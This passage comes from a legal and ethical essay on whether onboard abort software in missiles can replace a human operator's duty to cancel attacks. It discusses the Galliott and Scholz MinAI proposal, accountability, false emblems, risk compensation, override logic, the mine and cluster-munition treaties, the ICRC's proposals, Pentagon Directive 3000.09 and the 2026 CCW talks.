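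Brehm (2017) goes further in *Defending the Boundary*, arguing that people must exercise "active and constant" control over every individual attack, meaning continuous or at least frequent, periodic control. Brehm argues that they must also limit each attack in time and space so that they can recognise changes and adjust. A 30-second flight might fit between two periodic checks, but a 100-minute flight would not, so someone would need a way to communicate with the missile.

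Some states object that a general duty to supervise weapons after launch could make fire-and-forget missiles unlawful, although armed forces use them routinely. This is a good objection to a duty without exceptions, but it does not defeat the ICRC's position on precautions, under which attackers must gather information and intervene only as far as is feasible. It also does not support an air force that wants to remove a working link to its missiles.

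Whether advance instructions can satisfy the duty to cancel therefore depends on what else was feasible. If jamming makes a link useless, carefully chosen abort conditions may be all that the law can require after launch. But the instructions are not enough if an operator could have followed the missile and would have made civilians safer. This reading fits Article 57 better than a general ban on machine decisions or a rule that the operator is dispensable once the computer performs as well, because the article's requirements depend largely on what attackers can do in the circumstances.

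### The freedom not to strike

Shany and Shereshevsky raise an objection that would hold even if an autonomous weapon obeyed the law as well as a soldier, or better. The law of armed conflict permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, so a soldier is always legally free to hold back. Their example is George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War and once chose not to shoot an enemy soldier who was running half-dressed along a trench, holding up his trousers. Shooting him would have been lawful, so a weapon programmed to attack every lawful target would have fired.

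Shany and Shereshevsky see this freedom as part of human dignity. It lets soldiers act as more than instruments of war and lets the people they target hope that someone will relent.

An operator who can steer a missile has the same freedom. The operator might see a staff officer playing with a dog outside the headquarters and decide to spare him for reasons unrelated to Article 57. If a computer replaces the operator, nobody can make that choice during the flight.

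The objection is more convincing for a drone that finds its own targets than for a missile aimed at one headquarters, because a person chose that building and could have decided not to attack it. An artillery crew cannot stop a shell after firing it either, and nobody concludes that shelling a lawful target is therefore forbidden. Planners can also program the missile to abort whenever it detects a civilian they had not counted, which is more restraint than the law requires. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that weapons designed for restraint would weaken their argument, but point out that the restraint would itself be programmed.

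Shany and Shereshevsky find it difficult to argue that the law of armed conflict already prohibits autonomous weapons, so they look for firmer support in human rights law. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee, of which Shany was then a member, published General Comment 36, an interpretation of the right to life. It says that states should not develop or use autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgement unless it has been established that their use conforms with the right to life. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that human rights law should govern this question because the law of armed conflict does not address it. They acknowledge that states may not agree, and that a large enough reduction in suffering could outweigh their objection to autonomous weapons. Their argument is a serious moral reason to keep an operator, but its legal basis is still weak.

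### Who answers for a missed abort

Suppose a bus stops outside the headquarters while the missile is in flight, no operator is watching, the computer does not abort, and 20 passengers die. The computer cannot be guilty of a crime under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, which applies only to natural persons.

According to Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, a prosecutor would have to prove that the conduct was attributable to the accused, was connected with an armed conflict and amounted to a serious violation of the law. The prosecutor would also have to prove that the accused had the necessary state of mind, which under the Rome Statute generally means intent and knowledge, and took part in a way that the law recognises, for example by ordering the crime or assisting in it.

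A commander who relied in good faith on a well-tested abort function would probably lack the state of mind required for a crime. That would change if the commander knew that the software could not detect vehicles and still fired the missile into a street full of them. The crime would then be the launch, and the failure to abort would be one of its consequences. Commanders can also be criminally responsible for failing to control their forces or subordinates, but a missile is neither, so this rule would apply only if a person under the commander's control had committed a crime.

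The planners may be the most directly involved in the mistake, for example if they set the threshold for aborting too high. That could breach the duty to take precautions, but carelessness alone will often not amount to a war crime. The designers are less directly involved and may have written the faulty software in peacetime, long before anyone chose the target. Experts whom Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac consulted disagreed about whether a state's duty to take feasible precautions extends back to design and procurement or applies only to operations.

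Jensen denies that any of this leaves an accountability gap, because "those who plan or decide" includes commanders at every level and the people who develop, review and approve the weapon. Critics reply that sharing responsibility so widely leaves nobody fully responsible. They are right about criminal trials, because giving more people a duty makes it more likely that someone has breached it but no easier to prove that any one of them acted with intent and knowledge. A prosecutor would have an obvious suspect if an operator had seen the bus and kept the missile on course, but may have none if there was no operator.

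Armed forces can still act when prosecutors cannot bring a case. Jensen cites Laura Dickinson, who argues for administrative accountability through inquiries, sanctions and reforms. Without having to prove a crime, the armed forces could hold an inquiry, discipline the planner who set the threshold, and ground the missile until engineers had corrected the software.

The state is the easiest party to hold legally responsible. It is responsible for any breach of the law of armed conflict, not only war crimes, and for failures to act as well as actions. It might claim that the missed abort was an accident and so not a breach, or plead force majeure. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac explain that a state would normally be responsible for harm its agents could reasonably have foreseen, but might not be for a true accident. If tests had shown that the computer misses one dangerous case in ten, the state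 could hardly call a miss unforeseeable. A state also cannot rely on force majeure if it has assumed the risk of the situation.

A foreseeable error is not always a breach, because the launch may have been lawful despite the known risk. Much then depends on whether the software identified the bus. If it did and the missile struck anyway, a state that relies on the computer to perform the duty to cancel should have to accept that the danger had become apparent. It cannot claim that the computer replaces an operator and then, when the computer fails, treat it as only a part of the weapon. In the ICRC's view, only people can determine that an attack is unlawful, so the issue would be whether they were right to rely on the software. If the software never identified the bus, whether there was a breach depends under both approaches on the choice of weapon and the quality of the tests.

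This may all be hard to prove. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac warn that investigators may be unable to tell whether the user or the technology caused the harm, and a missile that hits its target usually destroys its own computer. An air force that relies on onboard aborts should therefore keep the mission plan, the exact software version and the test results, and have the missile transmit its last seeker images where possible. Some experts would make states strictly liable for harm caused by autonomous weapons, without proof of fault. If such a rule covered this missile, the passengers' families could claim compensation even if the launch had been lawful and nobody had been careless.

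## Whether stopping an attack is easier to delegate than starting one

Many moral objections to autonomous weapons concern machines that kill. According to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Peter Asaro argues that machines cannot appreciate the value of a human being or give reasons for what they do, and Robert Sparrow argues that a combatant must relate to the target as another human being, which a machine cannot do. An onboard abort spares people instead of killing them, so armed forces could perhaps leave that decision to a computer even if they should never let one choose targets. This reasoning is referred to here as the asymmetry argument.

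### The proposal for weapons that can refuse

Galliott and Scholz (2018), a former Australian naval officer and an Australian defence scientist, make the most detailed case for such a machine. *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* proposes "minimally-just" AI, or MinAI, which is software that averts attacks on protected symbols, protected sites and people who are surrendering. People still choose the target, but if the software detects something protected that the planners did not expect, the weapon abandons the strike and follows a fail-safe instruction.

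They contrast this with "maximally-just" AI, which would work out everything that the law and the rules of engagement permit, including what is proportionate, so it could also decide that an attack should go ahead. The most advanced prototype they know of is the "ethical governor", which checks a robot's proposed attacks against a list of constraints (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009, *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*).

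Galliott and Scholz argue that AI in weapons might have saved lives in several cases from the news. In their examples, someone kills people with a handgun stolen from a police officer, gunmen attack American schools with rifles, drivers run down pedestrians, and bombs hit religious sites. A guided bomb also hits a railway bridge as a passenger train crosses it, and a missile hits a Red Cross facility. A missile with AI could abort when its seeker recognises a red cross. Engineers could program weapons to avoid the locations of schools, hospitals and religious sites, and design guns that do not fire at people when held by an unauthorised person.

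The software they describe would not cover all these cases. The train had no protective emblem, its passengers were not surrendering, and a railway bridge is not normally a protected site. The software would not protect civilians who walk up to the door of an enemy headquarters either. To save either group, the missile would have to detect ordinary civilians, which is harder than recognising a cross. The software would also not stop a terrorist, who would use a bomb without it.

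Galliott and Scholz think engineers could build MinAI with existing technology and program its constraints as fixed rules, because recognising a red cross takes much less interpretation than judging proportionality. More ambitious software would have to settle conflicts between interests, which creates more opportunities for fatal errors. In 2018 they doubted that neural networks could cope with environments as open as a war zone, or that a powerful enough computer would fit into a disposable weapon. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so these doubts are now weaker.

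Their other reasons have held up better. Designers and planners decide in advance what the weapon must not hit, so any diversion closely follows human choices. If operators relied on machines for all their difficult moral decisions, their own judgement might deteriorate, and armed forces would struggle if the machines failed.

Galliott and Scholz also want states to share the code and training images openly. This would cut costs for poorer countries, expose weaknesses early and put moral pressure on manufacturers that leave the software out. Adding the software to an existing weapon would require a new legal review under Article 36, and they suggest making it a recommended standard in such reviews. They cite the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states reserved the right to reach further agreements as science improved weapons. They fear that a complete ban on AI in weapons would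 prevent all this.

Such software would have mistakes to catch. Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, cite an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian casualties. Some resulted from deliberate decisions that the military gain outweighed the harm, but human error caused the vast majority. People either missed signs that civilians were present or mistook civilians for combatants. Devitt and colleagues describe protective AI as a safety net that takes nothing away from what people already do.

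### The argument in steps

Galliott and Scholz do not set out their argument as a list of premises, but the asymmetry argument needs something like these:

1. People object to autonomous weapons because a machine chooses whom to kill.
2. A machine that can only refuse a strike never chooses a victim.
3. A mistaken refusal does much less harm than a mistaken attack.
4. People check targets as carefully as they would if the weapon could not refuse.
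5. Armed forces may therefore let a machine stop attacks even if they may not let it start them.

The opening premise is only partly true. *Warfare* (2026), an overview of autonomous weapons, lists gaps in accountability and in compliance with just war principles, as well as moral qualms about machines taking lives. Accountability is also a problem for a machine that can only call off attacks, because someone has to answer for the attacks it should have stopped but didn't.

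### Whether a refusing machine chooses a victim

In *AI in Weapons*, a conference version of the proposal, Scholz and Galliott write that MinAI "will never take active lethal or non-lethal action to harm protected persons". This is not true of a missile that turns away from a hospital and hits people in the next street, though it may be true of a gun that does not fire.

Apart from the legal limits on where a diverted missile may land, who chooses the crash point matters. If planners chose an empty quarry beforehand, people decided who would bear the remaining risk. A computer that selects the crash point during the flight is selecting whom to endanger, which is close to what critics of autonomous weapons object to.

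The premise is also doubtful if nobody else can stop the missile. Suppose an air force fires one missile at each of two headquarters, and a family arrives outside each building. The software aborts a strike when its confidence that civilians are present reaches 80 per cent. It reports 85 per cent at one building and 75 per cent at the other, so one family lives and the other dies. People chose both buildings and set the threshold, but the software's reading of two images determines which family survives.

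Defenders of MinAI can answer that both families would have died without the software. That is a good answer if the alternative was a missile nobody could stop, but not if the air force removed an operator who would have seen the second family.

The same recognition software can also help a weapon attack, because being able to tell an ambulance from an armoured vehicle helps a missile hit the armoured vehicle as well as avoid the ambulance. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes Athena AI, an Australian system that drew on Galliott and Scholz's ideas. It identifies protective symbols, non-combatants and signs of injury or surrender, then alerts an operator, who makes the decision. In *Eyes at the Edge*, an interview published by Inside Unmanned Systems, Bornstein, whose company makes Athena AI, mentions terminal guidance (steering a weapon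 in the last part of its flight) as an application where speed is crucial. A legal reviewer should therefore check what the missile does with each detection, not just what the software can recognise.

### What a false abort costs

Devitt and colleagues call the mistaken cancellation of a strike "false protection" and say it should be infrequent. The law does not oblige anyone to attack a lawful target, so false protection is not in itself unlawful, but it can lead to deaths. Suppose a missile is flying towards a rocket launcher that is about to kill six friendly soldiers. The software mistakes some laundry for a white flag, the missile diverts, and the soldiers die.

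Counting only lives, an abort is worthwhile on average if

pC > S + K

Here p is the probability that the danger to civilians is real, and C is the number of civilians who would then die if the strike continued. S is the number of people the strike would save, and K is the expected number of deaths at the crash point.

Suppose the software detects what may be a group of 20 civilians, and K is 0.1. If the target is a warehouse whose survival would lead to no deaths, S is zero and an abort is worthwhile whenever p is above 0.5 per cent. For the rocket launcher, S is six and p has to be above 30.5 per cent. The legal test is not a simple sum of deaths, but the example shows why a threshold that suits a warehouse may be far too low for a rocket launcher. Someone has to set the threshold for each target before launch.

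If the target poses no immediate threat, a mistaken abort usually leads to a second strike. The crew may have to face the enemy's air defences again, the enemy has been warned, and civilians who were absent the first time may be present the second. But the attacker can also check the target again before firing, whereas nobody can undo a mistaken strike on a bus full of passengers. A mistaken abort is therefore usually less harmful than a mistaken attack, but not when the target is about to kill people.

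### False emblems

An enemy can cause false aborts by painting red crosses on military targets. Galliott and Scholz call this perfidy under Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, but that is probably too broad, because the article prohibits only killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. Perfidy means leading adversaries to believe that they are entitled to legal protection, or obliged to give it, while intending to betray that confidence. Soldiers who drive up in a vehicle marked with a red cross and shoot someone clearly break this rule, but painting a cross on an ammunition store to keep missiles away does not in itself kill, injure or capture anyone.

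Using a false cross to divert a missile is unlawful whether or not anyone gets hurt, because Article 38 forbids improper use of the emblem. Under the Rome Statute, however, improper use is a war crime only if it results in death or serious injury. A false cross that sends a missile into an empty quarry would not meet that condition. If the diverted missile killed someone, a prosecutor could at least argue that the condition was met.

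A false cross gives the store no legal protection. An attacker who knows what is inside may still bomb it, subject to the usual rules.

The law is less clear about a pattern, mentioned by Galliott and Scholz, that software classifies as a red cross but people cannot see. Article 38 may not apply, because nobody has displayed a recognisable emblem, and Article 37 expressly allows ruses such as camouflage and decoys. But the pattern arguably abuses the same protection as a painted cross. Devitt and colleagues suggest new legal restrictions on deliberately deceiving protective software, which would be simpler than extending the existing rules.

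Galliott and Scholz's main reply to the problem of false emblems is that MinAI responds only to protected objects that planners did not expect. If planners know about the false cross on the ammunition store, they can program the missile to ignore it. Galliott and Scholz add that surveillance may pick up new red crosses because they are conspicuous, and that the attacker can check suspicious sites with the Red Cross.

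This deals with false crosses that planners know about, but it also lets through some of their mistakes. If they wrongly conclude that a hospital is a disguised command post, they will program the missile to expect a cross, and the software will not divert it. MinAI would be more useful where planners did not realise the building was a hospital. In 2015 American forces attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan, mistaking it for a military target, although it was on their no-strike list. The software might have prevented this if the sensor could make out the hospital's markings.

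Devitt and colleagues suggest that software should also look for contradictions. If a vehicle has a red cross and the outline of a tank, the emblem is probably false. Attackers could check whether a humanitarian organisation has registered a vehicle at that location. Outlines help less with buildings, since a clinic and an ammunition store can look identical from outside.

Galliott and Scholz discuss hidden patterns by comparing two experiments with altered stop signs. In the first, the software classified every altered sign as a 45 mph speed limit. In the second, the software first located the sign in the picture, then classified it, and was right every time. Galliott and Scholz argue that the first team had made the task unrealistic by cropping the pictures perfectly by hand. They admit that more research is necessary. A road sign seen from a car is also a poor substitute for a roof seen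 from a diving missile.

They go too far in concluding that false emblems do not weaken the moral case for MinAI. If false crosses work, enemies will paint more of them, and air forces will respond by setting missiles to ignore more crosses or by switching the software off. People in real hospitals would then lose some of the protection the software was supposed to give them.

### Whether commanders would check less

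Risk compensation means taking more risks because a safety device makes a mistake less dangerous. A commander might approve a strike after a hurried check because the missile will abort if there are civilians outside. *The Case for Ethical AI in the Military* (Galliott and Scholz, 2020) itself lists "complacency and responsibility transfer" among the potential consequences of MinAI.

A moderate loss of care in planning could cancel the software's benefit. Suppose careful planners still let through ten dangerous strikes in every 1,000. In five, the civilians are outdoors, where the software detects 90 per cent of such cases. In the other five, they are indoors, where it detects none. The software then reduces the number of dangerous strikes that go ahead from ten to 5.5 (0.5 + 5). If planners check less carefully and let through 20, split in the same way, 11 go ahead (1 + 10), which is more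 than with careful planning and no software. The benefit disappears once planners let through about 82 per cent more dangerous strikes than before.

Most of the evidence on risk compensation comes from road safety, and it is mixed. Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving less carefully, which offset the benefit and shifted some of the deaths to pedestrians. Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) found that Munich taxis with anti-lock brakes had no fewer accidents than those without them. But Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) found no significant evidence that drivers compensated for American seat belt laws by driving more dangerously.

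Automatic emergency braking resembles an onboard abort more closely than anti-lock brakes do, since it does nothing until a collision is imminent. Jessica Cicchino (2017) found that cars with both a collision warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead about half as often as similar cars without them. If the system made drivers more careless, the effect was evidently too small to cancel its benefit. Drivers can feel anti-lock brakes working every time they brake hard, and so learn how much risk the brakes let them take, but emergency braking rarely activates, so they have less chance to learn this.

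Compensation could be worse among commanders than among drivers. Drivers who rely too much on their brakes may get hurt, and they usually find out when a safety device fails. A commander is far from the target and may never be told that a family was inside the building. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, describe a related worry called moral buffering, in which people feel less guilt over a decision they can partly attribute to a machine. But a commander, unlike a driver, usually has lawyers and formal procedures to prevent careless decisions.

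Dobos and colleagues also report on the 2024 shooting experiments, in which on-screen labels made no significant difference, but these results are not conclusive. The 81 participants were officer cadets who could see the target for themselves, and the researchers had warned them that the labels might be wrong. A commander who approves a strike hours in advance has much less information and may have heard only praise for the missile.

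One remedy would be for air forces to extend the American rule against presenting post-launch abort as a way to reduce collateral damage so that it also covers onboard aborts. Planners would have to estimate civilian harm as if the missile could not abort, and would then have no reason to approve a strike they would otherwise have rejected. They could still privately rely on the missile to abort, so an air force should also compare how often its planners reject targets before and after it introduces the software.

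### When the operator and the computer disagree

If an operator and a computer both monitor the strike, designers have to decide what happens when only one of them signals a stop. The table compares four designs against a missile that has an operator but no abort software.

| Design | Only the operator signals a stop | Only the computer signals a stop | Effect on protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either can stop the strike | Strike stops | Strike stops | Adds the most |
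| Only the human can stop it | Strike stops | Strike continues | Adds a little if the computer's alerts help the operator |
| Only the machine can stop it | Strike continues | Strike stops | Removes the operator's protection and adds the computer's |
| The human can force a strike the machine refused | Strike stops | Strike stops unless the operator insists | Adds some, depending on how well operators judge refusals |

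Devitt and colleagues favour letting either stop the strike, accepting more false aborts in return for fewer missed ones.

This design also makes disagreements easy to resolve, which matters when only seconds are left. Designers can make the missile abort whenever either the operator or the computer signals a stop, so they don't have to decide which takes priority. Aviation does need a priority rule, because two aircraft on a collision course need compatible instructions. In July 2002 an air traffic controller told the crew of a Russian airliner to descend while their collision-avoidance system was instructing them to climb. They followed the controller and, over Überlingen in Germany, hit a cargo jet that was descending as its own system had instructed. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. Aviation authorities later made clear that pilots must follow the system.

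If only the human can stop the strike, the computer can at most advise, as Athena AI does. This avoids false aborts caused by the software alone, and operators can ignore a cross they know is false. But an alert helps only if the operator has time to read it and act. For a missile ten seconds from impact, this design gives up the computer's main advantage, speed.

The last design in the table lets a person insist on a strike that the software would stop. It could save the six soldiers if the operator can see that the white flag is laundry. It could also kill people whom the software correctly recognised as civilians. In *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue that incentives, automation bias and political pressure already undermine human oversight of military AI. An operator under pressure to destroy targets might come to routinely overrule the software.

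Arkin made it much easier for a human to stop an attack than to force one. *Communications of the ACM* quotes him comparing the stop override to "a big red button" marked "don't shoot". In the system that Arkin, Wagner and Duncan describe in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (2009), one operator can stop an attack instantly, without giving a reason. Forcing an attack that the ethical governor has forbidden takes two authorised people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. The system shows them each rule they may be breaking and reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wise to leave this option out, so that the system can err only on the side of not firing.

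They designed these rules for robots, and two people could hardly complete the procedure during a 30-second missile flight. On short flights, the operator could not in practice force a strike, so the missile would behave as if either could stop it. The procedure is more realistic for a cruise missile that can circle while people discuss what to do. For most other cases, Galliott and Scholz's method is better, because planners decide which emblems to ignore before launch, when they have time to look for evidence.

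The details of the logic matter too. In Arkin and colleagues' design, the final permission to fire is

F = G XOR O

Here G is true if the ethical governor permits firing, O is true if the operator has activated the override, and XOR gives a true result when exactly one of them is true. Suppose an operator sees a bus and activates the override while G is true, so that F becomes false. If the governor then also detects the bus, G becomes false and F becomes true again. Two correct decisions to stop have produced permission to fire, unless the two-person check prevents it. A missile should have a separate stop command, S, and use

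F = G AND NOT S

With this rule, a second signal to stop can never cancel the first.

If only the missile's computer can stop the strike, the effect depends on whether the air force gave up a working link to an operator. If it did, the computer will fail to stop some strikes that the operator would have stopped, though it will also catch some that the operator would have overlooked. The asymmetry argument cannot establish which group is larger, because it compares refusing to attack with attacking, not computers with operators.

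Adding an onboard abort is much easier to justify than replacing the operator with one. If the operator can still stop a strike and is as careful as before, every strike that the operator would have stopped still stops, and the computer stops some others. An air force then has to show only that false aborts, harm at crash points and less careful checking by operators do not outweigh that gain. To remove the operator, it would also have to show that the computer makes up for everything the operator would have caught, including dangers that no seeker can detect.

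Galliott and Scholz do not propose trading data links for abort software. They rely on "normal military targeting processes" to keep the risks of MinAI under control, and Devitt and colleagues assume that people will keep doing what they did before the safety net was added. An air force that gave up its data links to get abort software would remove part of what the proposal depends on.

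## What weapons treaties and proposed rules accept in place of human control

An air force that gives up its data links relies on the missile itself to protect civilians. States first accepted automatic safety mechanisms of this kind in 1907, for sea mines, which are often unwatched after the ship that laid them leaves.

### Mines, torpedoes and submunitions

In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, mines broke loose from their moorings and drifted into the paths of merchant ships. Hague Convention VIII, adopted in 1907, forbids unanchored contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them, unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo must become harmless once it has missed its target. Navies whose mines could not do this had to convert them as soon as possible,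 whereas Article 57 does not expressly require states to modify weapons.

The torpedo is the closest of these weapons to a missile, since its crew aimed it at a particular ship and in 1907 could not call it back. A designer can meet the rule by making the torpedo sink at the end of its run, which requires no information about who is nearby.

More exact rules for land mines appear in Amended Protocol II (1996) to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states also discuss autonomous weapons. When aircraft or artillery scatter anti-personnel mines, no more than 10 per cent may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it when an essential component, such as a battery, runs down. Together, the two mechanisms may leave no more than one mine in 1,000 working after 120 days.

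If 10 per cent of the mines fail to destroy themselves and the two kinds of failure are independent, the back-up may fail in at most 1 per cent of cases to keep the combined failure rate within 0.1 per cent (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001). To show that combined rate with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need 2,995 mines in a row without a failure, about a hundred times the 29 trials needed to show that an onboard abort detects 90 per cent of dangerous cases.

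The protocol accepts a mechanism in place of people keeping watch over anti-personnel mines laid by hand. Soldiers can either use mines that meet the same limits or use longer-lasting ones inside a marked area that military personnel monitor and that a fence or other barrier closes to civilians. They must normally clear the longer-lasting mines before they leave the area.

The protocol is less strict about scattered anti-vehicle mines. These need a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism and a back-up, but only "to the extent feasible", and the protocol sets no failure rate for them. Self-destruction destroys the mine, usually by exploding it, while self-neutralisation makes it inoperable but leaves it on the ground.

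The Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) requires similar mechanisms in the weapons it exempts from its ban. Under Article 2(2)(c), a munition does not count as a cluster munition if it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions and each one weighs more than 4 kg, can detect and engage a single target object, and has both an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature. The German SMArt 155 artillery shell, whose two submunitions scan the ground for vehicles, is a common example of an exempt munition.

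The convention sets no failure rate either, although self-destruction mechanisms had already performed badly in combat. *M85* (2007), a report by Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern for the charity Norwegian People's Aid, concluded that about 10 per cent of one type of self-destructing Israeli submunition had failed to explode in Lebanon in 2006, although tests had suggested a rate of about 1 per cent. An abort function could likewise fail more often in combat than in tests.

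### How far the precedents reach

The ICRC describes mines that explode on contact as rudimentary autonomous weapons because a sensor sets them off without human intervention. The required safety mechanisms do not make them more discriminating. A self-destructing mine still kills a child as readily as a soldier on its second day in the ground, and it may hurt someone when it self-destructs on the thirtieth. The mechanism mainly protects people who arrive after the fighting has moved on, whereas a missile's onboard abort has to protect people who are there during the attack, which requires some information about them.

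The cluster munition exclusion comes somewhat closer, because the submunition must be able to detect a target. But a submunition that finds and hits a tank meets this condition even if civilians are standing beside it.

The old rules are more useful for deciding what should happen after an abort. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 requires torpedoes to become harmless once they have missed their target. It does not cover missiles, but states could apply the same principle to a missile that turns away from a headquarters, since it has also missed its target. They could also follow the mines protocol and specify what share of aborted warheads may remain live, and for how long. A Storm Shadow that leaves 450 kg of unexploded munition in a field would be a problem under such a rule even if the abort had saved everyone at the target.

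The 1996 protocol lets armed forces lay mines without fencing or monitoring them if the mines self-destruct and meet its other technical limits. The forces must still follow the general rules, which require all feasible precautions to protect civilians and prohibit indiscriminate placement, so they still have to decide whether to lay mines in a given place at all.

Most states soon decided that these restrictions were not enough for anti-personnel mines. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 prohibits every mine designed to explode because of a person's presence, proximity or contact, including those that destroy themselves. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for self-destructing mines packed together with anti-tank mines, but the other negotiators refused and it did not join. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left the treaty because of the threat from Russia.

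The ban on anti-personnel mines shows that states may accept a mechanism in place of human control and later find it inadequate, but that does not mean they should reject onboard aborts. A mine lies in place for weeks and explodes under whoever steps on it, while a missile such as Storm Shadow strikes one place that people have chosen, within minutes or hours of launch. The comparison with mines is stronger for a missile that searches several streets for a target. Anti-vehicle mines, which remain lawful, show that states have been more willing to rely on mechanisms when the weapon reacts to objects rather than people.

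### The ICRC's proposed rule

The ICRC's proposed treaty rule for autonomous weapons would require that users be able, "to the maximum extent feasible", to supervise the weapon effectively, intervene in time and, where appropriate, deactivate it. If that is not feasible, the weapon would need an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism.

The ICRC interprets existing law as already requiring back-up deactivation. Its wording comes almost verbatim from the mines protocol's 1996 rule on scattered anti-vehicle mines.

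The ICRC's proposal does not settle whether supervision has to be feasible only on the day of an attack or also when the weapon is bought, and a treaty would need to. Suppose an air force could buy a cruise missile with a data link but chooses a cheaper one without it. Nobody can supervise the cheaper missile on the day of an attack, so if only that day counts, the air force has exempted itself from supervising it. If the purchase counts too, the air force must explain why it did not buy the link. Secrecy might be a good reason, since a missile that transmits is easier to detect, but a small saving would be a poor one.

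The mechanism is also only one of several requirements the ICRC proposes. The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. It would also limit how long and over what area the weapon operates and how many targets it may engage. The ICRC therefore accepts a mechanism in place of human intervention only where there should be no civilians to protect, however good the mechanism is.

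The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) illustrates the limit on targets with a bus that used to carry soldiers but carries civilians by the time the weapon strikes. A self-destruction mechanism would not protect the civilians, because it does not detect the change.

The ICRC's definition excludes missiles that only lock on to a target people have chosen, so its proposed rule would not apply to a Storm Shadow flying to a known headquarters. The proposal still gives little support to removing the operator when the missile may fly into a city, where the ICRC would not accept a mechanism alone, even though an air force could argue that the missile needs less supervision because planners examined the building beforehand.

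### The American directive

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, binds the American armed forces as policy. Its January 2023 version, which the revision ordered in June 2026 may replace, requires weapons to complete engagements within a time frame, an area and other limits that match what commanders and operators intend. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement" or get further input from an operator before continuing.

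Unlike the ICRC, the Pentagon expresses no preference between these two options. An onboard abort fits the directive well, because a missile that fails to find its target and flies to a crash point has ended the engagement.

The commander's intentions determine what must trigger the abort. If the commander's limits for the headquarters strike cover only place and time, this rule does not require the missile to abort when a bus stops outside, because it can still hit the right building at the right moment. If the limits also include a maximum number of civilians near the building, a missile that detects more must abort or request instructions. The directive therefore gives planners a reason to write down such limits, but does not require it.

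The directive also requires semi-autonomous weapons for unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if communications fail or deteriorate, they do not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. A drone that loses its link may therefore still attack the headquarters its operator chose, but it may not select another target itself.

That rule keeps a jammed weapon from attacking new targets elsewhere. It does not protect people who arrive at the original target, because the weapon may finish the attack without new information from its operator. A state that wanted to protect them could require the weapon to abort if it loses the link near a populated area. An enemy could then stop strikes by jamming the link, so commanders would probably want to decide for each mission whether the weapon should abort.

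The directive sets a higher standard for "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons, whose operators must be able to intervene and end engagements before unacceptable damage occurs, even after a malfunction. This is close to effective override, but the directive does not require every autonomous weapon to be operator-supervised.

### The negotiating text in Geneva

Since 2024 a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems has drafted possible elements of an international instrument under the CCW. One measure in its *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) is that states should ensure such weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" mechanisms to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves.

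The experts' "and/or" lets a state give the weapon a link, a self-destruct timer or both, even where a link would be feasible. Under the ICRC's rule, the timer would be acceptable only if supervision was not feasible. The experts' "should" is also weaker than "must", and their text does not define "timely". A state could therefore claim that a link complies even if it takes twenty seconds to use on a missile that flies for thirty, though the override would be little more than nominal.

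The draft text changed several times in 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the group on 1 September, the draft then under discussion still included "the ability to deactivate or neutralize" the weapon. It also included oversight by a responsible chain of command, limits on targets, time and area, and an assurance that only a human could change the weapon's target and mission parameters. In its working paper, the ICRC urged states to keep the measures on human control in full detail, but objected that the draft no longer limited the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature.

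The experts adopted their final report by consensus at the end of that week. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the report affirms that human control and judgement are needed to comply with international law, but Russia, the United States and others weakened the text. The final version dropped references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

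Human Rights Watch's list of what was lost does not include the deactivation measure, which suggests that some version of it survived, though the list may not be complete. For an onboard abort, the loss of reliability may matter as much, because the value of a mechanism that replaces a person depends on how often it fails, and the 1996 mines protocol shows that states can agree on a failure rate.

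The public record makes it hard to tell who resisted which measure on human control. The chair moved the paragraphs on these measures to an informal evening meeting on 3 September, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial transcript. Canada, France and South Korea were ready to accept that day's draft, while Switzerland and Austria called it a minimum. Austria later complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting.

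Türkiye stated its objections more openly. In another unofficial United Nations transcript, from 4 September, its delegate says that the references to human judgement and control create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. On this reading, a missile may fly part of its route without supervision. Türkiye also understood the paragraph on mission parameters to allow autonomous functions within parameters a person had authorised beforehand.

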